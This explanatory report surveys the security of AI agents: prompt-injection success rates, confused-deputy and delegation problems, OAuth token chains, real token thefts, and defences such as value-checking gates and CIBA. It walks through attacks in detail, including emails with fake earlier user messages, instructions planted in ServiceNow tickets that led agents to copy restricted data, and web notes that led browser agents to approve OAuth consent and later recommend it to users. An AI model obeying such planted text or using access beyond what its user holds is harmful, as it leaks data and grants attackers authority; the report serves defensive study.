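Assuming that attempts are independent is wrong in practice and often overstates the risk to a single target. With the original Shade and probes, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, 200 attempts would have broken about 98% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 45%. Some scenarios were much easier than others, so the successes clustered in the easier ones.

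VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth.

If attackers learn from failure, each new attempt is more likely to work than the last, so assuming that attempts are independent underestimates the chance that one will succeed. When one email reaches a thousand similar agents and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the average number of compromised agents is one, whether or not their failures are independent. But the average doesn't show how bad the worst case is, because similar agents tend to fail together. A typical email might compromise none of them, and an unusually good one might compromise hundreds.

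### Whether a model could ever be immune

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument, in simplified form, goes like this:

1. Whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts outside the prompt, such as whether a manager really approved a payment.
2. An agent can verify some claims about these facts but not others.
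3. An attacker can therefore sometimes make a false request look exactly like a genuine one.
4. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it must act with the same probability in both.

If an agent cannot distinguish an injected request from a genuine one, it follows either with the same probability, *q*. The attack succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that follows only 1% of these injected requests must refuse 99% of the genuine requests that look the same, however capable its model is.

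The conclusion is sound if such indistinguishable pairs exist, but the proof does not show that they always do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and say that whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify. An agent may be able to tell the two cases apart by requiring a signed approval, checking company records or asking the user. Human employees have the same problem with a perfect forgery, which is why a careful finance department phones to confirm a change of bank details. The argument therefore rules out immunity through careful reading alone, but not a system that is reliable because it checks the claims that matter. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

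Their experiments suggest that such attacks are already practical. In one, a model wrote emails to trick an email assistant into sending a reply its user had not authorised, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most successful emails usually contained a fake earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as permission. The same emails, without further changes, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

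Training a model to resist injection did not solve this problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to resist injected instructions. It sent an unauthorised reply 88% of the time when given emails that falsely claimed authority, compared with 54% for the original Llama model. Neither model sent anything in response to a set of 4,300 cruder injections that people had written, so resistance to familiar attacks evidently does not guarantee that a model will judge permission well.

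The measured gains are real and consistent with this argument. In the contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark, the harmful action was always clearly against the user's interests, such as adding a security hole to code. A model can learn to refuse such actions whatever the accompanying text claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested replies that would have been fine if the user had approved them, so the model could not rely on the action looking wrong. Their attacks generally had milder consequences, and the models they tested are older than those in the September system cards. Newer models might do better, but neither of the cards' main benchmarks directly tests replies like these.

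The risk depends largely on how often an agent's work involves serious actions that would be right if an unverified claim were true, such as approving a refund or merging a fix that a colleague has supposedly reviewed. These cases seem common on company platforms, where people constantly pass on requests and approvals in text.

Clearer instructions from users also help. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email contained one request that the agent was allowed to carry out and another, involving an outside contact, that it was not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had stated that external messages needed their approval. The same instruction reduced the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%.

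Reviewers and practitioners mostly doubt that models can be made immune to prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from published studies that existing defences reduce the risk but are not a general solution. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calling it an "unresolved problem". This view is compatible with rapid progress, because a model can fail much less often each year while its developer still cannot guarantee that it will not fail next time.

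### Attacks in the wild

There is much less evidence about real attacks than about tests. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May 2026. By May, these detections approached 1% of all the prompts Check Point observed. The report also describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load again in later sessions, so one successful attack keeps working. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection.

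Check Point's figure is probably good evidence that attempts are increasing, but it does not show how many succeed. A detection means that a filter found text resembling an injection, which might be a researcher's test or an attack that the model ignored. Part of the rise could come from better detection or from agents reading more outside content.

Some real injections are meant only to change what a model reports. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that use the web, lists suppressed and falsified information among the possible harms, alongside unintended actions and leaks. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. The writers were ordinary users of a public platform and needed only the ability to upload a paper.

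Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues required most attacks in their contest to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, because that answer is often all a user reads. The record of tool calls would contain the evidence, but it can be too long for a person to check. Even in that record, a leak may look like an ordinary request from an authorised account.

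## Agents that act with permissions the requester lacks

An agent can do damage by obeying a legitimate user if it has permissions that the user lacks. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. This risk differs from prompt injection, in which the instructions come from someone with no authority over the agent.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's FORTRAN compiler, which translated customers' programs into machine code, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Hardy and his colleagues wanted the compiler to record which language features customers used in a statistics file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

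Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It should have written the statistics with its own permission and the debugging output with the customer's, but it could not specify which permission the operating system should use for each.

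Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject every file in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two.

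Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to one object that also carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. The compiler would use a separate capability to write its statistics.

### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, so that (*s*, *t*) is in *R* if *s* may access *t*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action accesses a target and:

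(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*

In an example from Siu and colleagues, an authenticated employee, meaning one whose identity the system has confirmed, asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the human resources database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. The researchers say the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions.

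*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds that the deputy must act because of the user's request. This excludes cases where the agent would have opened the database anyway, for example to make a nightly backup.

Both definitions are too broad. When a customer ran Hardy's compiler, that request caused it to write to the statistics file, which customers presumably had no right to change. This meets both definitions, but Tymshare wanted the compiler to do it, whereas nobody there had agreed to let it write to the billing file for customers. A usable test must therefore also require that the resource's owner has not authorised the agent to use the resource for this kind of request, and a list of who may access what does not contain that information.

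### Similar failures

Writers use "confused deputy" in two senses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent that injected content manipulates into misusing its authority, and Surapani and colleagues likewise treat injection as a variant. Siu and colleagues keep the two apart, along with a third failure that they call capability misuse:

| Failure | Where the command comes from | What is wrong |
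|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy (narrow sense) | An authenticated user | The agent may access the resource, but the user may not |
| Indirect prompt injection | An unauthenticated source | The action does not serve the user's task |
| Capability misuse | Often the agent's own plan | The agent has permission, but the action does not serve the task |

One example of capability misuse is a cooking assistant that looks up a user's medical records when asked to suggest recipes. An agent has excess permission whenever its token allows more than its job requires, even if it never uses the extra access.

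These failures need different fixes. Slack AI searched only what the person asking could read, so it was not a confused deputy in the narrow sense, but planted text could still make it leak a secret. The salary agent, by contrast, could show an employee everyone's pay even if it ignored every injected instruction.

### Asking an agent that can write

In the outage story, the on-call agent cannot write code, but it gets the remediation agent to write it. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a multi-agent version of the confused deputy, in which a read-only agent "effectively gains Write access". The case also meets the formal condition, but the company set up the remediation agent to draft patches during incidents, so this is closer to the compiler writing to its statistics file than to the compiler overwriting the billing file.

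The risk comes from requests the company did not foresee. Suppose a misleading log line causes the on-call agent to ask for a patch that also removes a login check. The accounts, tokens and channel are the same as before. Ordinary software can confirm that the request came from the on-call agent during an open incident, but the remediation agent's model has to determine whether removing the login check belongs in the repair, which depends on what caused the outage.

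Models may be poorly prepared for this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they tend to trust output from earlier agents, and that developers generally do not train them to question a user's authority. The damage in this case is limited because the remediation agent cannot merge its own pull requests, so the on-call agent gains the ability to propose code but not to change what runs in production.

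### Searching on someone else's behalf

In the coalition's example, an employee named Alice is in the channel with the search agent. If the agent searches with its own account, which can read documents across the company, it may show Alice something she is not allowed to open. The coalition says the agent should search only what the requester is allowed to read.

That rule would fix the salary example, but it is incomplete in a shared channel, where everyone can see the agent's answer and Alice's colleagues may have fewer permissions than she does. The agent would have to include only information that every member is allowed to read, or answer Alice privately.

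The requester in the story is the on-call agent, which has no listed access to the company's chats or meeting transcripts. Under the coalition's rule, the search agent could return only what the on-call agent could have found itself, so it might miss the owner of the faulty code. To be more useful, the search agent needs to use some of its wider access for a narrow purpose, such as finding a name, and the company would have to decide which purposes qualify. Even when the requester is human, the coalition considers it error-prone to carry one person's permissions across several systems, and no standard protocol exists for doing so.

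### Agents that enlist other agents at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells help desk software to companies, and its Now Assist agents can find and enlist each other. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to obtain data that a user was not allowed to see.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up a channel that only an administrator could use and added two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. Costello then created a user account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions. When the administrator set the agents to work, they read a ticket that the user could not read and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's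 protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email.

By default, the agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation. Siu and colleagues recommend much the same rule for the salary agent, but here it let whoever wrote the ticket use an administrator's rights. In the narrow sense, the agents were not confused deputies for the administrator, who was entitled to read both tickets. But they acted on the instructions of the ticket's author, who was not entitled to read both.

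ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello agrees that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and blames the configuration. Customers can divide agents into small teams so a harmless agent cannot reach a powerful one. They can also require a person to review each action by tools that change records or send email. Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when tools run without such supervision.

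ServiceNow's position is accurate but not very reassuring, because customers have to know about the risk before they change the settings. The default settings made agents discoverable and put those in the same channel on one team, often without customers realising it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, and it describes a test rather than an attack on a customer. However, its account of the defaults is specific, and ServiceNow did not dispute that the behaviour occurs.

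### Why access to a tool is not enough

An administrator had approved the tools that ServiceNow's agents used. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two decisions that developers often merge: which tools an agent may use, and whether it may make a particular call with particular values. For example, a merchant may allow an agent to update the bank account that receives the merchant's payments without authorizing it to enter a thief's account number.

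Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a model's tool call against a policy before running the tool. LangChain, for instance, finds the tool by name, typically checks that the input has the right format, and runs the tool, so a correctly formatted account number would pass even if it belonged to a thief.

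The finding applies to the default setup. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve calls. Stripe customers can also restrict the toolkit's key, and Stripe's servers may run checks that the audit did not cover.

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker, to stand in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain ran the call in a demonstration with a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list. It also blocks unlisted tools, payments above a ceiling, and calls that lack a required safeguard against accidental repetition. No model takes part in its decisions or can change its policy.

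ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls made over 40 rounds by a model that read why its earlier attempts had failed and adapted. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted payment amounts that were not ordinary numbers.

The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is weaker. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test, but a program that wrongly refused 26% of such calls would still allow all ten about one time in twenty.

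Mellafe Zuvic also cites tests of how often models attempt unauthorised calls when an attacker presents the action as part of the task. The average rate was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 flagship models. Individual results varied widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such attempts. All the tests used one researcher's set of attacks in a sandbox, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either average.

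Checking values works well for payments because the operator can list the permitted accounts. It would be much less useful for the remediation agent because, although a company could restrict which files a patch touches, nobody can list every acceptable patch before an outage.

### What a human approves

A related gap remains when a person must approve each call, because the approval record can identify a command correctly but omit some of its effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and calls it "approval laundering", although it can happen without an attacker.

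The clearest example is `npm run build`, a command that runs whatever build script a project contains. In one copy of a project, the script only writes a file, while in another it also contacts a server. The policy allows writing files but forbids network access, so the right decision is to approve the command in the first copy and refuse it in the second.

A reviewer who sees only the command has the same information in both cases, so they cannot be certain of deciding both correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's indistinguishable emails present the same problem. The reviewer needs information that distinguishes the cases, such as the script itself. On a code host, another agent or an outside contributor may have written that script, and changing it changes what the approved command does.

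Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the commands did. They sorted the effects into six broad categories, such as changing files and using the network. The table shows how many records left out at least one category.

| Information used | All records (111) | Basic test cases (60) | Test cases shared across coding agents (40) | Runs on public projects (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
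| The record alone | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Plus general knowledge of the command | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus the project's own files | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The top row exaggerates the problem because it counts a record as incomplete if someone approved installing a software package and the installation wrote files, which any developer would expect. The middle row is closer to what an informed reviewer would miss. Both remaining cases among the public projects were tool calls that also used the network. The researchers chose those projects because their workflows could trigger further steps, so two in 11 is not an estimate for ordinary work.

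The study also does not show that anyone approved something they would have refused. Only eight of the 40 incomplete records included evidence that the command had received permission. None had enough evidence to link that permission to the exact files and effects involved.

To see whether better records would help, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads a project's files and predicts a command's effects before anyone approves it. They tested it on 18 workflows from new projects, and 17 of them ran. Adding the predictions to the records reduced the missing effects from ten to three. But the accompanying policy triggered another approval request in 17 of the 18 cases, including nine in which the command had no effects beyond those its name implied. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading. A stricter rule reduced the requests to seven but missed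 two of the seven cases in which the command alone did not reveal every effect.

### Whether this is an old problem

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, argues that the solution is capabilities, which have existed for 49 years. There is a good case for this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) points out that phones have had the same problem. An Android app without permission to see the user's location could get it through the system settings app. Two apps can also collude, for example if one reads a password and passes it to another that has internet access. Agents could get around permissions in either way. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the individual principles in their review of agent authorisation is new, and claim novelty only for how they combine and apply them.

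Capabilities would also have prevented some of the failures above. If Alice's request came with capabilities for only her own documents, the search agent could not use the request to open anyone else's. If the administrator had given ServiceNow's agents access to only one ticket, the planted text could not have made them read any others.

However, Hardy's solution relies on the compiler's code, in which one instruction saves statistics, another saves debugging output, and each always uses the right capability. An agent with capabilities for two files chooses between them based on its prompt, so text in the prompt can still make it choose the wrong one. Such a mistake can only damage objects the agent has received capabilities for.

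Adding capabilities to existing platforms may be awkward. Hardy warns that in systems that combined capabilities with older access rules, the disadvantages of both sometimes outweighed the benefits. Slack and GitHub already have accounts, memberships and scopes, so a company that adds capabilities for its agents will have to make them work with all three.

Someone also has to decide which capabilities to give. The on-call agent's request for "the code change that would solve this problem" does not specify any files. A person choosing them in advance would have to guess what will break, while a misleading log could influence a model choosing them during the incident. For this reason, Mellafe Zuvic rejects designs in which a model sets its own limits as circular. The Coalition for Secure AI considers authorising a request based on its meaning an unsolved problem. Siu and colleagues' framework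 covers one agent acting for one user and does not specify how authority should pass when that agent delegates work.

The objection is therefore correct about the failure and much of the remedy. But a system that uses agents must also turn a vague request into permission for particular objects, which Tymshare's customers did themselves when they typed the name of a file.

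## How identity and permission pass along a chain of agents

Hardy's compiler served one customer at a time on one computer, but a request to an AI agent may go through several other agents and platforms before the last platform acts on it. That platform usually receives only the credentials attached to the final request. The people, agents and services that permission passes through form a delegation chain.

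A platform authenticates a request to establish who is making it, and separately authorises it by checking whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular request. If Alice asks an agent to summarise a contract, and the agent's token also allows it to delete files, the platform will accept a deletion that Alice never delegated.

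Authentication is harder when an agent acts for someone, because there are two parties to identify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, treats identifying the agent's software as a separate task from identifying the user and what they delegated. In practice, services often log an agent's API call as if the user had made it.

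### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose Alice wants a scheduling agent to read her work calendar. The usual form of OAuth works like this:

1. The agent's software sends Alice's browser to the calendar company's authorisation server, along with the software's registered identifier and the scopes it wants.
2. Alice signs in, and the server shows her a consent screen with the name of the software and the access it has requested.
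3. Alice approves, and the server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE makes an intercepted code useless to any program other than the one that started the process.
5. The software attaches the access token to each request it makes to the calendar.
6. When the access token expires, the software may use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one without asking Alice again.

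Alice is not involved after step 3. The calendar has a record of which access she approved, but not of what she wanted the agent to do with it.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for exchanging tokens, describes a bearer token as one that a client can present "without any additional proof of eligibility". The calendar will therefore accept the token from the scheduling agent, from another agent that received a copy, or from a thief. Some services instead issue sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a cryptographic key that the rightful holder keeps. South notes that FAPI, a strict version of OAuth for banking and other high-risk uses, requires them.

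### Impersonation and delegation

Token exchange is meant for a service that has received a token and needs to call another service. The first service sends the token to an authorisation server, which can issue a new one for the next call, often with narrower scopes and a shorter lifetime. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute.

The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the user, Alice, so the next service cannot tell the caller from her. Under delegation, it identifies Alice as the person whose rights are in use and the agent as the "actor" using them. If that agent delegates to another, the server can nest the earlier actor inside the new actor's entry, which preserves the history.

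If an agent sends the server only the user's token, it can receive only a token for impersonating the user. If it also sends its own token, the server may issue one that names both, but the standard does not require this. A service that receives a token with a nested history of actors must base its access decision on the user, the current actor and the token's other main contents. It must ignore earlier actors, who are listed for investigators.

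Exchanging a token does not cancel the old one, unless the server adds a rule such as single use. The two tokens are not linked after the exchange, so if Alice revokes the old one, the new one may keep working until it expires.

### A three-step chain

Alice asks a planning agent, in a chat channel, for a summary of a supplier contract. The planning agent opens a ticket for a search agent, which reads a document store and puts its answer in the ticket. The store holds eight documents, and the contract is document 3. The three parties may read:

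- Alice: *A* = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
- Planning agent: *P* = {2, 3, 4, 6}
- Search agent: *S* = {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}

The documents that all three may read are the intersection of these sets:

*A* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* = {3, 4}

If the planning agent forwards a token with all of Alice's access, the search agent can read all of *A*, including documents 1 and 2, which its own account cannot open. If the search agent also keeps its own token, it can read all eight documents. The table shows how the search agent's credentials affect its access and the store's log.

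| Token the search agent uses | Documents it can read | Who the store's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The search agent |
| Alice's, forwarded | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Alice, perhaps with the planning agent's software |
| Exchanged, with impersonation | 3, 4 | Alice |
| Exchanged, with delegation | 3, 4 | Alice, with the search agent as actor and the planning agent as an earlier actor |

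The last two rows assume that the authorisation server limits the token to documents everyone in the chain may read. The document store could not apply this limit from the names in the token, because the standard requires it to ignore earlier actors, here the planning agent. It would allow *A* ∩ *S* = {3, 4, 5}, so the authorisation server has to remove document 5 before it issues the token.

The other two platforms record even less. The chat log shows that Alice posted a message, and the ticket log shows that the planning agent opened a ticket and the search agent replied. Unless the agents copy an identifier from one platform to the next, an investigator has to match the entries by time and wording. That may be impossible if the planning agent was handling twenty similar requests at the time.

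When agents communicate through a platform, the first row of the table is the likely case. A ticket or chat message carries text, and the search agent normally acts on it with its own token, so Alice's identity is lost unless someone has built a separate way to pass it on. Pasting a token into the ticket would be worse, because anyone who can read the ticket could use it.

The intersection is a sensible default, but it can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose the information Alice needs is in document 5, which she and the search agent may read but the planning agent may not. The intersection would block the search. If the search agent could send its answer directly to Alice, the planning agent would never see the document, so its lack of access would not matter. The intersection also includes document 4, which the task does not require. A token for this task would cover only document 3, but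 an ordinary scope such as "read documents" can't express that limit.

### Shared and leftover tokens

Agents often share one token because it is easier to set up. If five copies of the search agent share a token, the log shows one account making all the requests, so an investigator cannot tell which copy read a document. To stop one misbehaving copy, an administrator also has to cut off the other four.

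A token that stays valid after its task ends creates a different risk. Alice needs the summary once, but if the search agent keeps a token that lasts for a month, text it reads next week could lead it to use her access again. Someone who stole the token could also use her access directly.

South describes revoking tokens along a chain of agents as largely unsolved, because some kinds of token let their holder make further tokens without contacting the original server. The paper suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. For example, if a token allows only three reads, the damage is limited even when revocation arrives late.

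### Thefts of stored tokens

The largest well-documented theft of an AI product's tokens involved Drift, a chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft sold to businesses. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their client records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, so a secret typed into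 a support case could open another system.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

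Okta, which sells sign-in software, was another customer whose tokens the attackers stole. According to IronCore Labs, a security vendor, Okta said it avoided a breach because its tokens worked only from approved network addresses. Okta is describing its own defences, but its explanation fits how bearer tokens work, since the restriction meant that having a token was not enough to use it.

A similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about business competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that an attacker used a previously compromised GitHub token to add code to the service that connected Klue to its customers' other software. The code collected OAuth access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the service, disabled the GitHub token and replaced the OAuth credentials. It has since banned that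 kind of long-lived GitHub token in favour of credentials that expire automatically. The security company CrowdStrike investigated but could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, counts more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected. The stolen tokens were for services including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive. Google's count of 700 included organisations that were only potentially affected, so the two counts are not comparable.

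In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel also suffered a breach through another company's software. An employee used Context.ai, a small AI tool with OAuth access to Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker who had compromised Context.ai took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and read customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace these credentials and closed the incident in October. The Context.ai compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

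None of these reports attributes the breach to anything an AI agent did. The attackers wanted the tokens, and would have wanted them even if ordinary software had held them. But an agent that works across a company's chat, email and files needs access to all three, so companies that adopt agents probably create more places where one theft exposes several platforms.

### Impersonation at ServiceNow

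An attacker could have exploited CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, without stealing anyone's token. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record, states that someone who had not signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The platform had relied on a shared secret and an email address, neither of which proved identity. TechInformed quotes AppOmni's Costello, who also found this flaw, as explaining that outside services such as Slack identified themselves to ServiceNow with the same secret for every customer. ServiceNow then needed only an email address to link a request to a particular employee, which bypassed the company's normal sign-in, including any second authentication step.

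On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched the flaw on most of the systems it hosts, and it disclosed the flaw in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

AI agents did not cause this flaw, but *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) reports Costello's view that they greatly amplify its effects. Someone who impersonated an administrator could direct agents to act with the administrator's rights, and the agents would be behaving as designed. By contrast, the agents' behaviour was itself the problem in Costello's other ServiceNow finding, where text planted in a ticket led agents to enlist each other.

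### When an agent gives the consent

An OAuth chain starts when a person approves access on a consent screen. An agent using that person's browser can click the approve button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to do this.

Hossen built agents from an open-source browser framework and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and ran them on a test server that treated every request as coming from a signed-in user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page described an access request as blocking the export and linked to a consent screen on another site. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide listed an outside address to register as a webhook, which meant the service would automatically send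 notices of billing events to that address.

With no defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). They did so even when the consent screen included a request to review the details first. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, no agent attempted either action in 92 runs.

The 53 approvals are more troubling because the user had asked only for a summary. The webhook runs are less clearly unauthorised, since the user had asked the agent to do whatever the guide listed. Hossen counts them as unauthorised because the user never chose the address. That rule is reasonable for billing data, but stricter than some users would expect.

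Hossen then tried two defences. One was an instruction telling the model that only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorise an approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording, the same instruction had reduced approvals to 1 in 10. A test with such labels could make a defence look much better than it is.

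The other defence was a check at the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, such as a particular app and account, and it rejected anything else. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

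The authorised list was empty in every attack run, so any working check would have rejected the requests and earned the same perfect score. In a better test, the task named one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested the wrong account in all five runs, and the service blocked it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and made no request.

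The check also needs a list. In the experiment, either Hossen wrote the list or a simple program extracted it from tasks with fixed wording. Real requests are less uniform, and a real service would need to know that an agent was controlling the browser. The samples were also small, and ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Both models are older than those in the September system cards. In a smaller test on the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in only 4 of 10 runs, so the results depend heavily on the model.

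In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's final answer to the user still recommended approving the injected access request as a next step. A user who trusted that answer might then approve the request, giving the authorisation server a genuine human approval for something an attacker had started.

### Separate identities and narrower tokens

The most basic fix is to give each agent its own identity, so that administrators can tell from a log which agent acted and can remove one without affecting the others. Companies already do this for ordinary programs. South describes SPIFFE, a standard for issuing programs short-lived identities that software replaces automatically. SPIFFE works best inside systems that one organisation controls, because the issuer has to know where each program is running. Microsoft and Okta have developed identity products for agents, but as of October 2025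 these worked together only to a limited extent.

If an administrator revokes a compromised agent's tokens but leaves its registration in place, the agent may be able to get new tokens. South recommends deleting the identity itself and notifying every connected system.

Narrower tokens limit what each agent can do. With token exchange, the planning agent would ask the authorisation server for a token that lets the search agent read document 3 for a few minutes. The server can refuse if Alice has withdrawn her permission, but every step needs another request to the server, which adds delay. The Macaroon and Biscuit token formats avoid this delay because an agent can add restrictions to a token itself, and the next agent cannot remove them. However, they make permission harder to withdraw. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework helps by notifying connected services of a revocation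 almost immediately, but only if those services have adopted it.

For sensitive actions, the server can ask the user for approval again through another device. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is CIBA. The agent sends its request to the company's sign-in service, which prompts the user on a device they registered earlier. The agent receives a token only after the user approves. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, lists CIBA as a solution for agents that work while their user is away.

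CIBA would probably have stopped Hossen's agents from approving access on their own, since a browser agent cannot press a button on the user's phone. It would not protect a user who approved on the agent's advice or who had stopped reading the prompts.

### Signed records of delegation

Several proposals would record the chain in a form that services can verify. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that confirms who the user is. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) goes further by defining standard fields for an agent's identity and abilities and a way to check its delegation chain. It is one person's proposal, and the OpenID Foundation has not adopted it as a standard, despite its title and version number.

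Google's Agent Payments Protocol records more about what the user wanted. When Alice tells an agent to buy something, she signs an "Intent Mandate" containing her instructions. Approving a particular purchase creates a "Cart Mandate". For tasks she has authorised in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. This works better for shopping than for fixing an outage, because a price limit and a product description can be precise.

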